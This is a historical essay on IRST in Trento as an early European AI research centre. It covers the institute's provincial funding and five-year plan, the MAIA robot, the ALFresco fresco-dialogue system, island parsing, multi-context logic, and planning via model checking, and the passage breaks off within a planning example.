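# IRST in Trento as an early European artificial intelligence research centre, 1985–2007

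## How a provincial institute took up artificial intelligence, 1985–1988

The Istituto per la Ricerca Scientifica e Tecnologica (IRST) was a research institute at Povo, near Trento in northern Italy. It began in the 1970s as a materials science laboratory and added artificial intelligence (AI) in 1986. Its researchers later built a mobile robot, a conversational system for exploring medieval frescoes, and formal methods for reasoning and planning. IRST belonged to the Istituto Trentino di Cultura (ITC), whose main funder was the Autonomous Province of Trento. In 2007 it passed to ITC's successor, the Fondazione Bruno Kessler. It is hard to settle whether IRST ranks among Europe's early and leading AI centres, partly because much of the record comes from ITC's own bulletins and its researchers' CVs.

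### Why the Province went on paying

A provincial law of August 1962 created the Istituto Trentino di Cultura (ITC), with 50 million lire for the first year and at least 20 million for each year after. Bruno Kessler signed the law as president of the provincial government and was still ITC's president in 1986. The statute, which the institute's *ITC Dossier* reprinted that year, allowed ITC to found courses of higher study. ITC used this power to set up a non-state university in Trento, which it ran until the Italian state took it over in 1982.

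That left the Istituto Trentino di Cultura (ITC) without its largest task. Kessler argued that ITC should continue in the first issue of its bulletin, *ITC Informa*, launched in 1986. Bureaucratic rules now bound the university, he wrote, whereas ITC could move quickly, work with industry and deal with research bodies abroad. When the provincial government named its members of ITC's board, it asked, as a condition, for a permanent applied research laboratory that would develop the local economy.

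Kessler made the political case for research in November 1986, at the opening of the new buildings of the Istituto Trentino di Cultura (ITC). In the speech, printed in the next issue of *ITC Informa*, he described research as a duty that came with Trentino's special autonomy within Italy. The area had moved late from farming to industry, and he feared its isolation. He said that nobody holds every piece of the puzzle, but a community without any is left out. He admitted that the money could have gone to needs that looked more urgent in a mountain province.

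ITC's budget for 1986 was 15.8 billion lire, a large sum for such a small place. The Province supplied 8.5 billion as its membership fee and about 3.1 billion through a research contract, while work for outside clients brought in just over 0.6 billion. Excluding buildings, ITC assigned roughly 9.5 billion lire to its research centres, of which IRST received 8.3 billion.

### The founding date and the new director

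Publications of the Istituto Trentino di Cultura (ITC) disagree about when IRST began. One page of ITC's dossier describes IRST as active in materials science from 1976, but the list of scientific committees gives 11 July 1978 beside its address. Kessler also said 1978, and credited the initiative to the physicist Fabio Ferrari, by then the university's rector. The list may have swapped IRST's date with that of ITC's mathematics centre, which it dates to September 1976. Mario Miranda, who helped to start that centre, recalled proposing its meetings in 1978 and opening the first in May 1979. A swap would fit both histories except for Kessler's remark, so 1976 is the more likely year for IRST. On either date, IRST existed for most of a decade before it had an AI programme.

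The change came with a new ITC board, which took office on 8 March 1985. That year it appointed Luigi Stringa, an industrial manager from the Selenia–Elsag electronics group, as director of IRST and named a scientific council to advise on the research programme. Corrado Mencuccini, a physicist from Rome, chaired the council, and its best-known member was Carlo Rubbia, a Nobel laureate in physics. The council had no professor of computer science. Its other members included a biophysicist, a chemist, a professor of automation, and Giorgio Musso, head of central research at Elsag.

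Stringa said he wanted to run research as a business. IRST would have planning and management control, performance-based pay, and service staff to handle maintenance and editing for researchers. The Istituto Trentino di Cultura described the aim as producing research worth 15 to 20 billion lire a year by 1990 and selling about 30% of it to industry as prototypes, licences and consultancy.

### The five-year plan and what came of it

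ITC's board approved IRST's five-year plan on 10 February 1986. The plan set up two divisions, one for materials science and one for AI, and its budget covered both without a separate figure for AI.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 34 | 50 | 66 | 78 | 82 |
| Technicians | 15 | 27 | 40 | 51 | 62 |
| Management and services | 24 | 32 | 42 | 46 | 46 |
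| Total staff | 73 | 109 | 148 | 175 | 190 |
| Cost (billion lire) | 9.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 15.7 |

Planned spending over the five years totalled 66.7 billion lire, about a third of it for buildings and equipment. Of the 34 researchers planned for 1986, 25 were to be new graduates and only four senior scientists. New graduates would still make up more than half of the researchers in 1990. The plan budgeted 100 million lire a year for a senior researcher and 40 million for a new graduate, so IRST was proposing to train its own specialists in a field where it had almost none.

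Hiring lagged behind the plan from the start. During 1986 the full-time staff rose from 36 to 64, nine short of the 73 in the plan's table. IRST also had more than ten part-time consultants. The Istituto Trentino di Cultura nevertheless reported that IRST had met or exceeded every objective of the plan.

The Istituto Trentino di Cultura's *ITC Informa* (1987) announced 36 new posts at IRST for 1987, on top of seven already authorised. These would have brought the total to 107, close to the planned 109. The next year's budget suggests that many of the posts stayed empty. In early 1988, *ITC Informa* expected about 60 new staff at IRST, while the original plan called for only 39 that year. If the staffing target was still 148, IRST had entered 1988 with around 90 people, nearly a fifth below plan but more than double the number two years earlier.

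Income from clients lagged much further behind. In the 1988 budget the Province provided 89% of ITC's revenue of just over 22 billion lire, while research income, most of it IRST's, came to about 1.1 billion, or around 5%. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 30% target, which applied to IRST alone and to the end of the plan, but the gap is wide enough to show that IRST was still far from covering its own costs.

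### Stringa's case for AI

Stringa explained the choice of subject in an essay for the first bulletin, calling AI a triple challenge: scientific, technological and social.

Stringa thought the scientific difficulty was that AI drew on linguistics, philosophy, psychology, mathematics and computing, whose specialists did not share a language. He described two ways of working. In the "method of ideas", a researcher writes a program to test a hunch and formalises the result afterwards, if at all. This had produced expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, usually by applying hand-written rules. In the "method of theories", the researcher states the problem in exact mathematical terms before experimenting. This had led to logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Stringa complained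 that people often took expert systems for the whole of AI.

His technological argument was about hardware, which was improving faster than software. He wrote that computers performed about a million additions a second at the end of the 1970s. Modestly parallel machines had since reached 30 to 45 million, and he expected highly parallel designs to go well beyond that.

The part on AI's social effects reads best today. Stringa wrote that more than half the workforce of the most industrialised countries already handled information, yet computers accepted only rigid, artificial commands and rejected a request over one small mistake. He expected AI to let ordinary people use them. He also warned that some categories of worker would shrink, and that privacy and information security would raise new problems, including legal ones. Society might have to rethink how it shared out roles, tasks and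 "perhaps even access to power", because access to information and to AI systems could become an instrument of power. He also worried about how using such systems would affect people's behaviour and emotions.

Kessler was more optimistic about jobs. In his November speech he wondered whether unemployment came from introducing new technology too slowly. Stringa at least conceded that some people would lose out, but he proposed no remedy. None of the research the AI Division reported for 1986 dealt with these questions.

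### The AI Division at work

The division started, in ITC's own words, "practically from zero". Its plan named four working areas, along with an "observatory" for new topics.

*Interfaces* covered how a machine receives information from the world through vision, speech and, eventually, written language. Computer vision extracts a description from an image, such as which digit a pattern of ink represents. Speech recognition has to turn a continuous sound wave into words, and Stringa thought no one had more than partly solved it.

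The group began its work on expert systems by buying and studying the commercial packages for building them, intending to develop a system with a local company. It also planned work on tutoring programs with the Scuola Superiore G. Reiss Romoli, a training school in L'Aquila. The partners were interested in teaching programs that were not tied to a single subject, which would require a model of how a student thinks.

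*Models* meant mathematical logic. The more a logical language can express, the harder it generally is for a computer to draw conclusions in it. The researchers studied this standard trade-off, looking at first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", and several extensions of it. They also worked with the university's mathematics department to set up a laboratory for computer algebra, in which programs manipulate formulas instead of numbers.

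*Tools* meant the machines and networks. In the first half of 1986 the division acquired a Hewlett-Packard computer, three Sun workstations, an Explorer and a Symbolics. The last two were designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI.

The first AI contract came from Elsag, the Genoa company that Musso represented on the scientific council. It covered 18 months of work on character recognition from March 1986. Stringa directed the work himself, and Elsag was to pay 150 to 200 million lire depending on how useful the results were. By the end of the year the group had part of a reader for handwritten digits running on the Symbolics machine. The program took a black-and-white image of a digit, thinned the strokes to a skeleton one line wide, and described the skeleton as a set of elementary lines. It then extended and grouped the lines so that similar ones fell into the same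 class. Such steps aim to capture the structure that two people's sevens share despite differences in thickness and slant. The Istituto Trentino di Cultura gave no recognition rate, so it is not known how well the method worked.

Stringa and his colleague A. Zorat also wrote a program that let researchers define operations on black-and-white images as algebraic equations, then save and reuse them. In speech recognition, the group worked directly on the sound wave as it changes over time. It proposed using artificial speech as an aid, which generally means generating a candidate sound and comparing it with the one heard. At this stage, the group intended the design to grow from recognising single words to "perhaps" continuous speech without a change of architecture.

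The division had published little by the end of 1986. It listed one published article, about collecting laboratory data, and one submitted article, on the image algebra. The materials scientists, who had been working for years, listed several paragraphs of publications. There was also less outside interest than the lists of partners suggest. Selenia signed a general agreement on AI research, but the Selenia contract with a stated price, 120 million lire, was for laser sources. The Istituto Trentino di Cultura reported contacts and requests to collaborate with Rank Xerox, Digital and Hewlett-Packard, but no contracts. Elsag's contract is weak evidence that IRST had won a reputation on the open market, because Elsag belonged to the group that Stringa had come from and had a seat on IRST's council.

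The rest of the institute also moved towards AI. By early 1987 the materials division had begun work on sensors for machine vision, and ITC described IRST as concentrating all its skills on a single line of research in AI. The new work on materials for electronics was to cost 10 billion lire over two years.

### How early was 1986?

In the first half of 1986, while its workstation network was still being tested, ITC declared that IRST's image as an AI research centre was established outside Italy. Judging by the dates, IRST did not have much of a head start over other centres. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh were working on machine intelligence in the 1960s, and the Politecnico di Milano had an AI project from 1971. ITC itself described IRST's work on vision as part of research that Elsag and many foreign universities were already doing.

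Italy had an AI community before Trento had an AI laboratory, as a conference held near the city in December 1986 shows. IRST helped pay for the meeting, which covered the logical foundations of programming languages for AI. It was attended by 76 researchers, 11 of them from institutions abroad. Two of the three scientific organisers came from the universities of Rome and Pisa. Kazunori Ueda, from the Japanese project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, explained why his colleagues had chosen logic programming.

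IRST looks earlier when compared with other institutes set up outside the universities with AI as a main subject. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the Swiss institute IDSIA both date from 1988, two years after Stringa's division began work, though the Turing Institute in Glasgow had opened in 1983. The two-year lead was also short, since the division spent much of its first year buying computers and hiring graduates. The projects that made IRST well known, including the MAIA robot and the language systems of Oliviero Stock's group, date from 1988 or later.

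## The MAIA robot and the ALFresco dialogue system, 1988–1997

Stringa intended MAIA (Modello Avanzato di Intelligenza Artificiale, "advanced model of artificial intelligence"), a project that included a mobile robot, to combine IRST's separate lines of AI research in one system. Oliviero Stock's language group built ALFresco, a smaller attempt at integration that let people explore fourteenth-century Italian frescoes by typing questions, touching pictures and following links. Stock (1994) presented the two together as prototypes in *Natural language in multimodal human-computer interface*.

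### The argument for MAIA

Stringa made the scientific case for MAIA with Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *A project for an intelligent system* (Poggio and Stringa, 1992), they started from the view that a truly intelligent system must be able to learn, meaning that it should improve its own functioning by exploring and interacting with its surroundings. They concluded that such learning should be the main goal of AI, and that the right test bed was an integrated system combining speech, vision, natural language and expert systems. They proposed to begin with two learning problems, recognising faces and updating the map of the institute that the robot used to navigate.

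The step from learning to integration is the weaker part of this argument. A robot that moves and listens can gather its own experience, but many learning problems need only one sense. Poggio's own work at IRST, for example, needed only pictures of faces, not a robot. *Face recognition* (Brunelli and Poggio, 1993) compared two ways of identifying people. On the test sets, measuring features such as nose width and chin shape gave about 90% correct answers, while matching the image directly against stored templates gave no errors.

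Integration also had a managerial purpose. Paolo Traverso, who directed the computing centre of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), said in an interview, FBK's *MAIA* (2018), that Stringa expected a shared long-term goal to help several research areas grow in parallel. IRST set up groups in vision, speech recognition, machine reasoning, language, knowledge-based systems and human factors, each led by an established researcher. The microsystems division was to make smart sensors for the robot. Traverso was speaking three decades later, in the foundation's own magazine, but his account fits Stringa's wish to run research as a business with a common plan.

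### What the robot could do

FBK dates the robot to 1988 and says it was meant to be a concierge for IRST's guests. For that job, it had to find its way around, understand what people said and decide how to respond. IRST's researchers worked on all three abilities, often in separate projects.

*Bridging the gap between planning and reactivity* (Cattoni, Di Caro and colleagues, 1994) described a navigation system for large buildings such as hospitals and malls. A planner can use a map to work out a route before the robot sets off, but the map will not show a person who steps out of an office. A purely reactive robot can avoid that person because it responds to its sensors at once, but it has no route to return to. The system used a layered architecture to get the benefits of both. In such designs, one layer generally chooses the route while a faster one deals with obstacles.

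Building the map was a harder problem. In *Synthesis of Indoor Maps in Presence of Uncertainty*, Fusiello and Caprile came close to what Poggio and Stringa had planned, with an IRST robot that explored indoor spaces and drew its own map without any preparation of the rooms. The robot measured distances with ultrasound. Because its movements and measurements were both uncertain, it could only estimate its position. It did this with a Kalman filter, which weights each new piece of information by its reliability, and combined the estimate with sightings of landmarks. Fusiello and Caprile tested the robot in a real environment that they described as fairly simple.

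The clearest figures from the robot work are for speech. *Techniques for robust recognition in restricted domains* (Antoniol, Cettolo and Federico, 1993) describes a system for an operator who controls one or more robots by voice from a distant workstation. The speech data came from "Wizard of Oz" simulations, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. The system interpreted 90.9% of sentences correctly. It also detected 89.1% of the sentences that had nothing to do with its task, but doing so meant rejecting 16.4% of the valid ones. The paper describes these results as preliminary. In 1986 IRST had hoped "perhaps" to reach continuous speech, and by 1993 it had done so for a narrow set of commands from an operator at a workstation, which is an easier case than a visitor talking in a corridor.

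Several of these parts came together in a transport mission called MAIA '94. Antoniol, Caprile and colleagues (1995), in *The Mobile Robot of MAIA*, treated navigation, speech recognition and planning as three aspects of the ability to interact with the outside world reliably and without supervision. HelpMate, a hospital delivery robot, could already find its own way, but machines of its generation still had little capacity to interact with their users. Antoniol and colleagues therefore did not see navigation as the main gap in the field.

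The project got as far as an integrated scenario, but it is unclear how often the robot completed such missions. Running errands on spoken command is also a much simpler task than receiving guests. The three abilities in the scenario did not include learning, which Poggio and Stringa had made the project's central purpose.

IRST also integrated different abilities on a smaller scale, without the robot. The computer vision bibliography VisionBib lists, under *Face Analysis, Poggio and the MIT Group*, two IRST papers from 1995 on recognising people by face and voice together. Stringa and Poggio co-wrote one of them with others and were among the inventors on a related US patent from the same year. Combining face and voice evidence to identify someone is much easier than building a general system, and it has an obvious use.

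By 2018 the robot was a museum piece. Traverso said that FBK no longer pursued robotics or the integration of AI in a single system, although research areas begun under MAIA continued. Traverso recalled that AI had suffered in the 1990s because researchers tested their methods on toy problems, such as moving blocks on a table with operations that could never fail. Running a robot in a real building was one way to avoid that mistake. But Traverso regarded robotics as only one area of AI research, and thought that much of its attraction came from its appeal to the public.

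### Stock's parsers

Stock came to IRST in 1988 from the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council (CNR) in Rome. FBK's *Curriculum Vitae of Oliviero Stock* also records that he spent time at Berkeley and at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in 1982–1983, and coordinated the CNR's strategic project on AI in 1986 and 1987. At IRST, he led ten or eleven researchers in language processing and five or six in expert systems. His appointment was important for an institute that had planned to hire mostly new graduates.

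Much of Stock's early work was on parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Words and phrases often have several possible analyses, and a simple program that backtracks after a wrong guess may analyse the same words repeatedly. Chart parsing, which Martin Kay and Ronald Kaplan introduced in 1973, avoids this repetition. The program numbers the points between words and stores each phrase it finds as an "edge" from one point to another. Finished phrases are called inactive edges, while unfinished ones are called active edges and are stored with a note of what is missing. Once the program has found that "an immediate call" is a noun phrase, it can reuse that result in every later analysis.

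A standard chart parser starts at the beginning of the sentence and usually works towards the right. This suits speech poorly, because the first word may be the one that the machine recognised worst. Stock, Falcone and Insinnamo (1988), in *Island Parsing and Bidirectional Charts*, proposed a chart that grows in both directions from "islands", the possible words that the speech recogniser scores above a high threshold. Words with middling scores can fill the gaps between islands, and the parser ignores the rest at first. Each active edge records which stretch of a grammar rule it covers, since the missing parts may lie on either side.

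Their example was "The boss wants an immediate call to Milan", with "boss" and "Milan" as the islands. One of the grammar's rules allows a sentence to consist of a noun phrase, a verb, another noun phrase and a prepositional phrase. The parser uses it as follows:

1. Starting from "Milan", the parser extends leftwards to "to" and gets the prepositional phrase "to Milan". It stores this as the last part of a possible sentence.
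2. Starting from "boss", it extends leftwards to "the" and then rightwards to "wants". It now has the first two parts of the same kind of sentence.
3. "An immediate call" contains no island. The unfinished sentence needs a noun phrase after "wants", so the parser looks for one there and finds it.
4. The parser adds this noun phrase to "the boss wants" and joins the result to "to Milan", which completes the sentence.

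If noise had hidden the word "call", the parser could have used the context on both sides to predict a noun there and sent the recogniser back to search for one. The program also finishes all the work that starts from islands before it turns to the doubtful words, because weak guesses would otherwise quickly fill the chart.

The example is easy, with clear word boundaries and no ambiguous words, and Stock and colleagues did not report a trial on recorded speech. Satta and Stock showed in *Formal Properties and Implementation of Bidirectional Charts* (1989) that the method was computationally feasible, and in *A Tabular Method for Island-Driven Context-Free Grammar Parsing* (1991) they presented an algorithm that could start from any choice of words without producing redundant partial analyses. At a university in Barcelona, Ageno and Rodriguez built a parser that basically followed the IRST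 approach and used it to compare ways of choosing and extending islands (*Using Bidirectional Chart Parsing for Corpus Analysis*).

ALFresco took typed questions, so it had less need for island parsing. It used WEDNESDAY 2, a chart parser that Stock designed with Italian in mind and described in *Parsing with Flexibility, Dynamic Strategies, and Idioms in Mind* (1989). Subject, verb and object can come in any of six orders in Italian, even in writing. Stock gave the example *Un itinerario molto noioso ai visitatori ha prescritto la guida* ("The guide has prescribed a very boring itinerary to the visitors"), where the itinerary comes first and the guide last. WEDNESDAY 2 leaves the choice of subject open until it reaches the main verb, then uses the candidates' meanings to choose between them. An itinerary cannot prescribe anything, so the parser makes it the object and later takes the guide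 as the subject.

The parser handled idioms similarly. It read the words literally until enough of a known idiom had appeared, and only then added the idiomatic reading.

### A conversation about a fresco

Stock described ALFresco's design in 1991 in *Natural Language and Exploration of an Information Space*. The system ran on a Sun workstation with a touchscreen and a videodisc of Italian art from the publisher Rizzoli. It used a formal knowledge base to reason about frescoes, painters, towns, monuments, and the people and events in the pictures. The group put material it could not formalise, such as the opinions of art critics, in a hypertext network.

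In a session that Stock reproduced, the user first asked whether Ambrogio Lorenzetti had ever painted a sacred scene with an angel. ALFresco named the *Annunciation* and identified the angel as Gabriel. The user then typed "Who is this person?" while touching the figure of Mary on the screen.

The program analysed the words as the user typed them and accepted the touch at the same moment as the word "this". The parser worked out the structure of the question, using the knowledge base to discard readings that made no sense. Another component then turned the result into a logical expression.

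The words "this person" could still mean anyone in the scene. The touch was ambiguous too, because ALFresco linked each item in a picture to a region of the screen, and the regions overlapped. The region for the annunciation, for instance, could include the region for a figure taking part in it. But the words ruled out the event and the touch ruled out the other people, leaving only Mary. ALFresco looked up her entry in the knowledge base and gave her name. When the user asked for an enlargement, it displayed one.

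This was easier because fourteenth-century frescoes usually show a sacred scene with familiar figures. Stock limited ALFresco's descriptions to the foreground, leaving out the backgrounds, which could show any scene from the real world. The same method would have been harder to apply to a picture of a crowded street.

Later questions depended more on remembering what had already been said. The user asked who had influenced Lorenzetti, and ALFresco answered Giotto. The user then asked where "this master" had seen the light, an idiom for being born, and ALFresco correctly gave Giotto's birthplace. After two more turns about Lorenzetti's home town, Siena, the user asked to see "a fresco of the master in a monument of the town". "The master" now meant Lorenzetti again, and ALFresco played a film of *The Effects of Good Government* and offered a button marked "description".

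To follow such shifts, the program kept two lists of the things under discussion, one arranged by turns in the conversation and the other by fresco. It gradually stopped considering items unless they were mentioned again. In Italian the user can leave out the pronoun in "Where was he born?", so ALFresco could still answer "Bethlehem" to a question about Giotto if the infant Jesus had come up in the previous turn. By 1996 Stock's group had added a diagram that showed which earlier turn ALFresco had connected each question to. The user could correct a wrong connection on the screen instead of explaining the misunderstanding in words.

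ALFresco also estimated what the user was interested in. It grouped its knowledge into areas of interest, such as towns, periods and schools of painting. Each mention of an item raised the score of its area, and explicit mentions raised it more. Part of the increase spread to related areas, such as nearby towns. The program used these scores to choose comparisons when it wrote descriptions. For example, pressing the button for *The Effects of Good Government* produced a short text that dated the work to 1338 and referred to a fresco by Maso di Banco from the same period and another work by Lorenzetti in Siena. Buttons in the text led to pictures and the critics' comments.

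### Asking and browsing

Stock combined dialogue with browsing because each could make up for a weakness in the other. A language system could discuss only what its designers had represented formally, which excluded most of what critics write about style. Links could lead the user to such material without the program having to interpret it. Hypertext users got lost among too many links, and a typed question let them go straight to what they wanted. Many users also start without a clear question and need to browse before they can ask one.

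Stock also argued that curiosity about art grows slowly, as people get answers to their own questions and come to a work prepared for it. Giving them more than they are ready for, he thought, has no good effect. He called this well known but cited no studies. In *Multimodal Information Exploration* (1997), Stock, Strapparava and Zancanaro later described exploration as a fundamental part of learning. Poggio and Stringa had said much the same of machines, but in ALFresco the person explored and learned.

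Combining browsing with dialogue meant that a user might read a critic's text and ask a question about it that ALFresco could not understand. The program therefore displayed such texts differently, for example as an open book, to distinguish them from the sentences it had composed. Stock also chose not to let browsing change the estimate of the user's interests, because the estimate was rough and he thought a few idle clicks should not affect the rest of the conversation.

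Neither the 1991 paper nor Stock's later accounts of ALFresco report an evaluation with users. They give no error rates and no comparison with ordinary hypertext, so it is unknown whether people found more, learned more or enjoyed themselves more with ALFresco. The published conversation came from a real session, so the parts worked together on at least one varied series of questions, though Stock presumably chose a session that went well. Stock's argument depended on how ALFresco coped with visitors who had no idea what it could understand, and the published session does not show this.

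Stock, who designed ALFresco, wrote in *Intelligent Interfaces for the Exploration of our Cultural Heritage* (1997) that the group had demonstrated the system widely and that others often mentioned it as a reference in the new field of intelligent multimedia. *Looking at ALFresco from the Standard Reference Model Viewpoint* (Stock, Strapparava and Zancanaro, 1997) describes it in terms of a common architecture for multimedia presentation systems, which made its design, but not its usefulness, easier to compare with that of other systems. By then Stock was turning to portable museum guides. He wrote that ALFresco might serve for exploring art at home, but that nothing could replace seeing the real thing.

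## Formal reasoning and planning, 1988–2003

IRST set up a group on machine reasoning as part of the plan behind MAIA. Fausto Giunchiglia joined as a senior researcher in 1988, the same year as Stock. He had spent two years as a doctoral student at Stanford and a year in the AI department at Edinburgh. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Giunchiglia, 2023), he headed a research laboratory at IRST in 1992–1993, worked as a project manager from 1994 to 1997 and led the Automated Reasoning Systems division in 1998–1999. He also taught, first at Genoa and from 1992 at the University of Trento, which made him a full professor in 1999.

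Giunchiglia and his colleagues developed a logic for reasoning from several points of view, and planners for actions that may go wrong. Luciano Serafini was his main partner on the logic, while Paolo Traverso and Alessandro Cimatti did much of the work on planning. Giunchiglia's CV lists all three as former students, along with Paolo Bouquet, Chiara Ghidini and Marco Roveri, who wrote several of the papers discussed below. IRST had set out to train its own specialists, and in this field it seems to have succeeded, though Traverso's entry in the CV is dated 1985, before Giunchiglia came to Trento.

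### Contexts and bridge rules

A program that reasons by logic needs a stock of facts. The simplest design puts them all into one theory, but the meanings of words and the assumptions change from one subject to another. Giunchiglia and Bouquet (1998), in *A Context-Based Framework for Mental Representation*, gave the example of the name "Hobbes", which refers to a talking tiger in a comic strip and a philosopher in a textbook. The rules for drawing conclusions can also differ. One can reasonably conclude that there is no direct flight from Glasgow to Moscow if the airport's timetable shows none, but not that the prime minister has no phone if Rome's phone book doesn't list him.

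A multi-context system keeps such bodies of knowledge apart. Each context *c* is a triple (L, Ω, Δ):

- L is the context's own logical language, which fixes what it can express.
- Ω is its set of axioms, the facts it takes as true from the start.
- Δ is its set of inference rules, which derive new facts from old ones inside the context.

The notation *c* : φ means that the formula φ holds in context *c*. A bridge rule links contexts, and has the form

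*c*₁ : φ₁, …, *c*ₙ : φₙ ⟹ *c*ₙ₊₁ : φₙ₊₁

The system consists of a set of contexts and a set of bridge rules. If each premise of a bridge rule holds in its own context, the system may add the rule's conclusion to another context.

For example, one context might hold John's beliefs on 31 January and another his beliefs on 1 February. A bridge rule can take any sentence about "today" in the first context and add the corresponding sentence about "yesterday" to the second. If the first context contains "today is sunny", the rule adds "yesterday was sunny" to the second. Copying the sentence unchanged would make it a claim about 1 February.

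An early application was representing beliefs about other people's beliefs. Modal logic, the usual tool for this, adds an operator to the language so that "John believes that p" becomes a single formula. In *Multilanguage hierarchical logics* (1994), Giunchiglia and Serafini instead proposed separate languages, one for talking about John and another for what John believes. They proved that their systems could reproduce the theorems of the most common modal logics, and argued that the systems also had intuitive properties that modal logics lacked.

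### Two observers and a box

Bridge rules determine what a program may derive, but a logic also needs a semantics, which defines when its formulas are true. Ghidini and Giunchiglia supplied one, Local Models Semantics, based on two principles. Locality means that reasoning uses only part of what is potentially available, called the context. Compatibility means that the reasoning in different contexts must fit together.

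Ghidini and Giunchiglia (2002), in *What is Local Models Semantics?*, explained both with a "magic box" of six sectors in two rows of three. The box contains exactly two balls. Mr. Blue looks in from a short side and can see a ball on the left, on the right or in both places. Mr. Pink looks in from a long side and can also see a ball in the centre, a position that does not exist in Mr. Blue's view. Neither can judge depth, so two balls in line look like one.

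A local model is one possible state of affairs as a single context describes it. Mr. Blue has three local models: {left}, {right} and {left, right}. Mr. Pink has six, three with one ball and three with two. Together these make 18 possible pairs. Because both observers are looking at the same box, if one sees a single ball, the other must see two. This rules out the six pairs in which each sees only one ball, and the remaining 12 form the model of the whole system.

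Now suppose that Mr. Blue sees a ball on the left and none on the right, while Mr. Pink sees no ball in the centre. The system can work out the rest of Mr. Pink's view:

1. It keeps only the pairs in which Mr. Blue's view is {left}. Three remain, with Mr. Pink seeing {left, centre}, {left, right} or {centre, right}.
2. It discards the two that have a ball in the centre.
3. Only {left, right} is left, so Mr. Pink sees a ball on each side.

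Neither fact would have been enough alone. The system also never had to express Mr. Blue's "left" in Mr. Pink's terms.

Ghidini and Giunchiglia argued that often nobody has a complete description of the world, in reply to the obvious objection that it would be easier to describe the box as a grid and calculate each view from it. Organisations that build databases independently, for example, may each hold a partial view of something that no one can fully reconstruct. The same can happen with the box. Two balls fit into six sectors in 15 ways but produce only 12 pairs of views, because some arrangements with the balls in different rows and different columns look the same to both observers. If such arrangements are forbidden, each of the nine that remain gives a different pair of views, so the two views together determine where the balls are.

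The semantics also allows for ignorance within a single view, because a context is a set of local models and can contain more than one. If a wall hides all but the left position from Mr. Pink, and he sees no ball there, his context contains {centre}, {right} and {centre, right}. "There is a ball in the centre" is true in two of these models and false in the third, so the context does not determine whether there is one.

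The example clarifies the definitions. Listing every compatible pair is easy with two observers and six sectors, but would quickly become impractical for larger databases.

### McCarthy's alternative

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wanted to handle contexts inside one logic. His *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993) uses the formula ist(*c*, *p*), which states that proposition *p* is true in context *c*. For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and "Holmes is a Supreme Court justice" is true in the context of US legal history. Both of these statements belong to an outer context that can refer to the other two. "Lifting axioms" in the outer context relate what is true in one context to what is true in another. Given ist(*c*, *p*), a program can also enter context *c*, derive *q* from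 *p*, and leave with ist(*c*, *q*).

One of McCarthy's applications resembled the database problem that interested Ghidini and Giunchiglia. The US Air Force and General Electric might both keep prices for the same jet engines but make different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. McCarthy proposed using lifting rules to translate both sets of prices into a third, richer context. A bridge rule could instead connect the two databases directly.

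Bouquet and Serafini (2003) acknowledged in *On the difference between bridge rules and lifting axioms* that the outer context has an advantage. Because lifting axioms are sentences, a program can reason about them and may discover that one is redundant or leads to a contradiction. McCarthy hoped to go further and build systems that could step outside their current context and drop one of its assumptions, such as the presence of gravity. The disadvantage is that the outer context must be able to express the facts of every context it connects, so in effect it duplicates their contents. In a multi-context system, the designer can choose whether to add an outer context.

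Bouquet and Serafini also found that the two methods differ in what they can derive. They considered two bridge rules: from *p* in context 1, infer *q* in context 2; and from *q* in context 2, infer *r* in context 1. Suppose *p* holds in context 1. The first rule then gives *q* in context 2, and the second gives *r* in context 1. This proves a new theorem in context 1, that if *p*, then *r*.

The matching lifting axioms, ist(1, *p*) → ist(2, *q*) and ist(2, *q*) → ist(1, *r*), do not yield ist(1, *p* → *r*). The formula ist(1, *p*) means that *p* is true in every situation context 1 allows. If *p* is true in only some of these situations, ist(1, *p*) is false and the first axiom has no effect. Unlike a bridge rule, which can pass on a supposition, a lifting axiom passes on only what already holds throughout a context.

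Bouquet and Serafini proved that no choice of lifting axioms avoids this in general. Other formulas built with ist can reproduce a set of bridge rules, but the proof requires a finite number of contexts that share the same finite language. The translation also has to enumerate all the models instead of converting one rule at a time. Conversely, Serafini (2004), in *Comparing Formal theories of Context in AI*, reported a proof that a multi-context system can reproduce the ist-based logic, and concluded that multi-context systems were the more adequate formalism.

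Serafini had helped to invent the approach that was found to be more general. This does not affect the proofs, but it is a reason to check what they cover. They concern a propositional logic by Saša Buvač and Ian Mason, which cannot express "for every context". McCarthy's own examples include such statements, for instance when they give each moment in time its own context. The proofs therefore show that bridge rules are more general than one precise version of McCarthy's idea, but not that they could do everything he wanted.

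It is also unclear whether McCarthy or Giunchiglia proposed contexts first. Ghidini and Giunchiglia wrote that McCarthy and Giunchiglia had proposed them independently in the late 1980s. But the paper they cited for Giunchiglia's definition is from 1993, and McCarthy had raised the problem in print in 1987. McCarthy and Giunchiglia were in touch by the early 1990s. Giunchiglia was a visiting fellow at Stanford from 1990 to 1994, and McCarthy thanked him for discussions that had helped develop the ideas.

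### Planning for actions that can fail

In an interview with FBK, Traverso complained about toy problems in planning, the field in which he had made his name. One example is the blocks world, where no move ever fails. He also said that AI had got little credit for results that did reach the market.

Classical planners of the time were designed for problems with a known starting state and exactly one outcome for each action, so a plan could be a simple list of actions. If a robot's gripper may slip, the plan must also specify what to do after a failure.

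IRST's planning researchers borrowed their solution from model checking, which engineers use to find errors in circuits and communication protocols. A model checker takes a finite system of states and transitions and determines whether every possible behaviour satisfies a stated property. A planner can model the world in the same way, with each action leading from a state to a set of possible next states. The property is that the goal is reached, and the planner looks for choices of action that satisfy it. Cimatti, Traverso, Enrico Giunchiglia and Fausto Giunchiglia published the idea in 1997. According to Fausto Giunchiglia's CV, the main international planning conference honoured their paper in 2008 as an influential one from ten years earlier.

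How strongly the goal must come true is a matter of choice. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguished three kinds of plan. A small example shows the difference. A robot has to move a block from a table to a shelf, and has three actions:

- *Grasp* leaves the block either in the gripper or still on the table.
- *Place* moves the block from the gripper to the shelf and always works.
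- *Throw* sends the block from the table either to the shelf or to the floor, where the robot cannot reach it.

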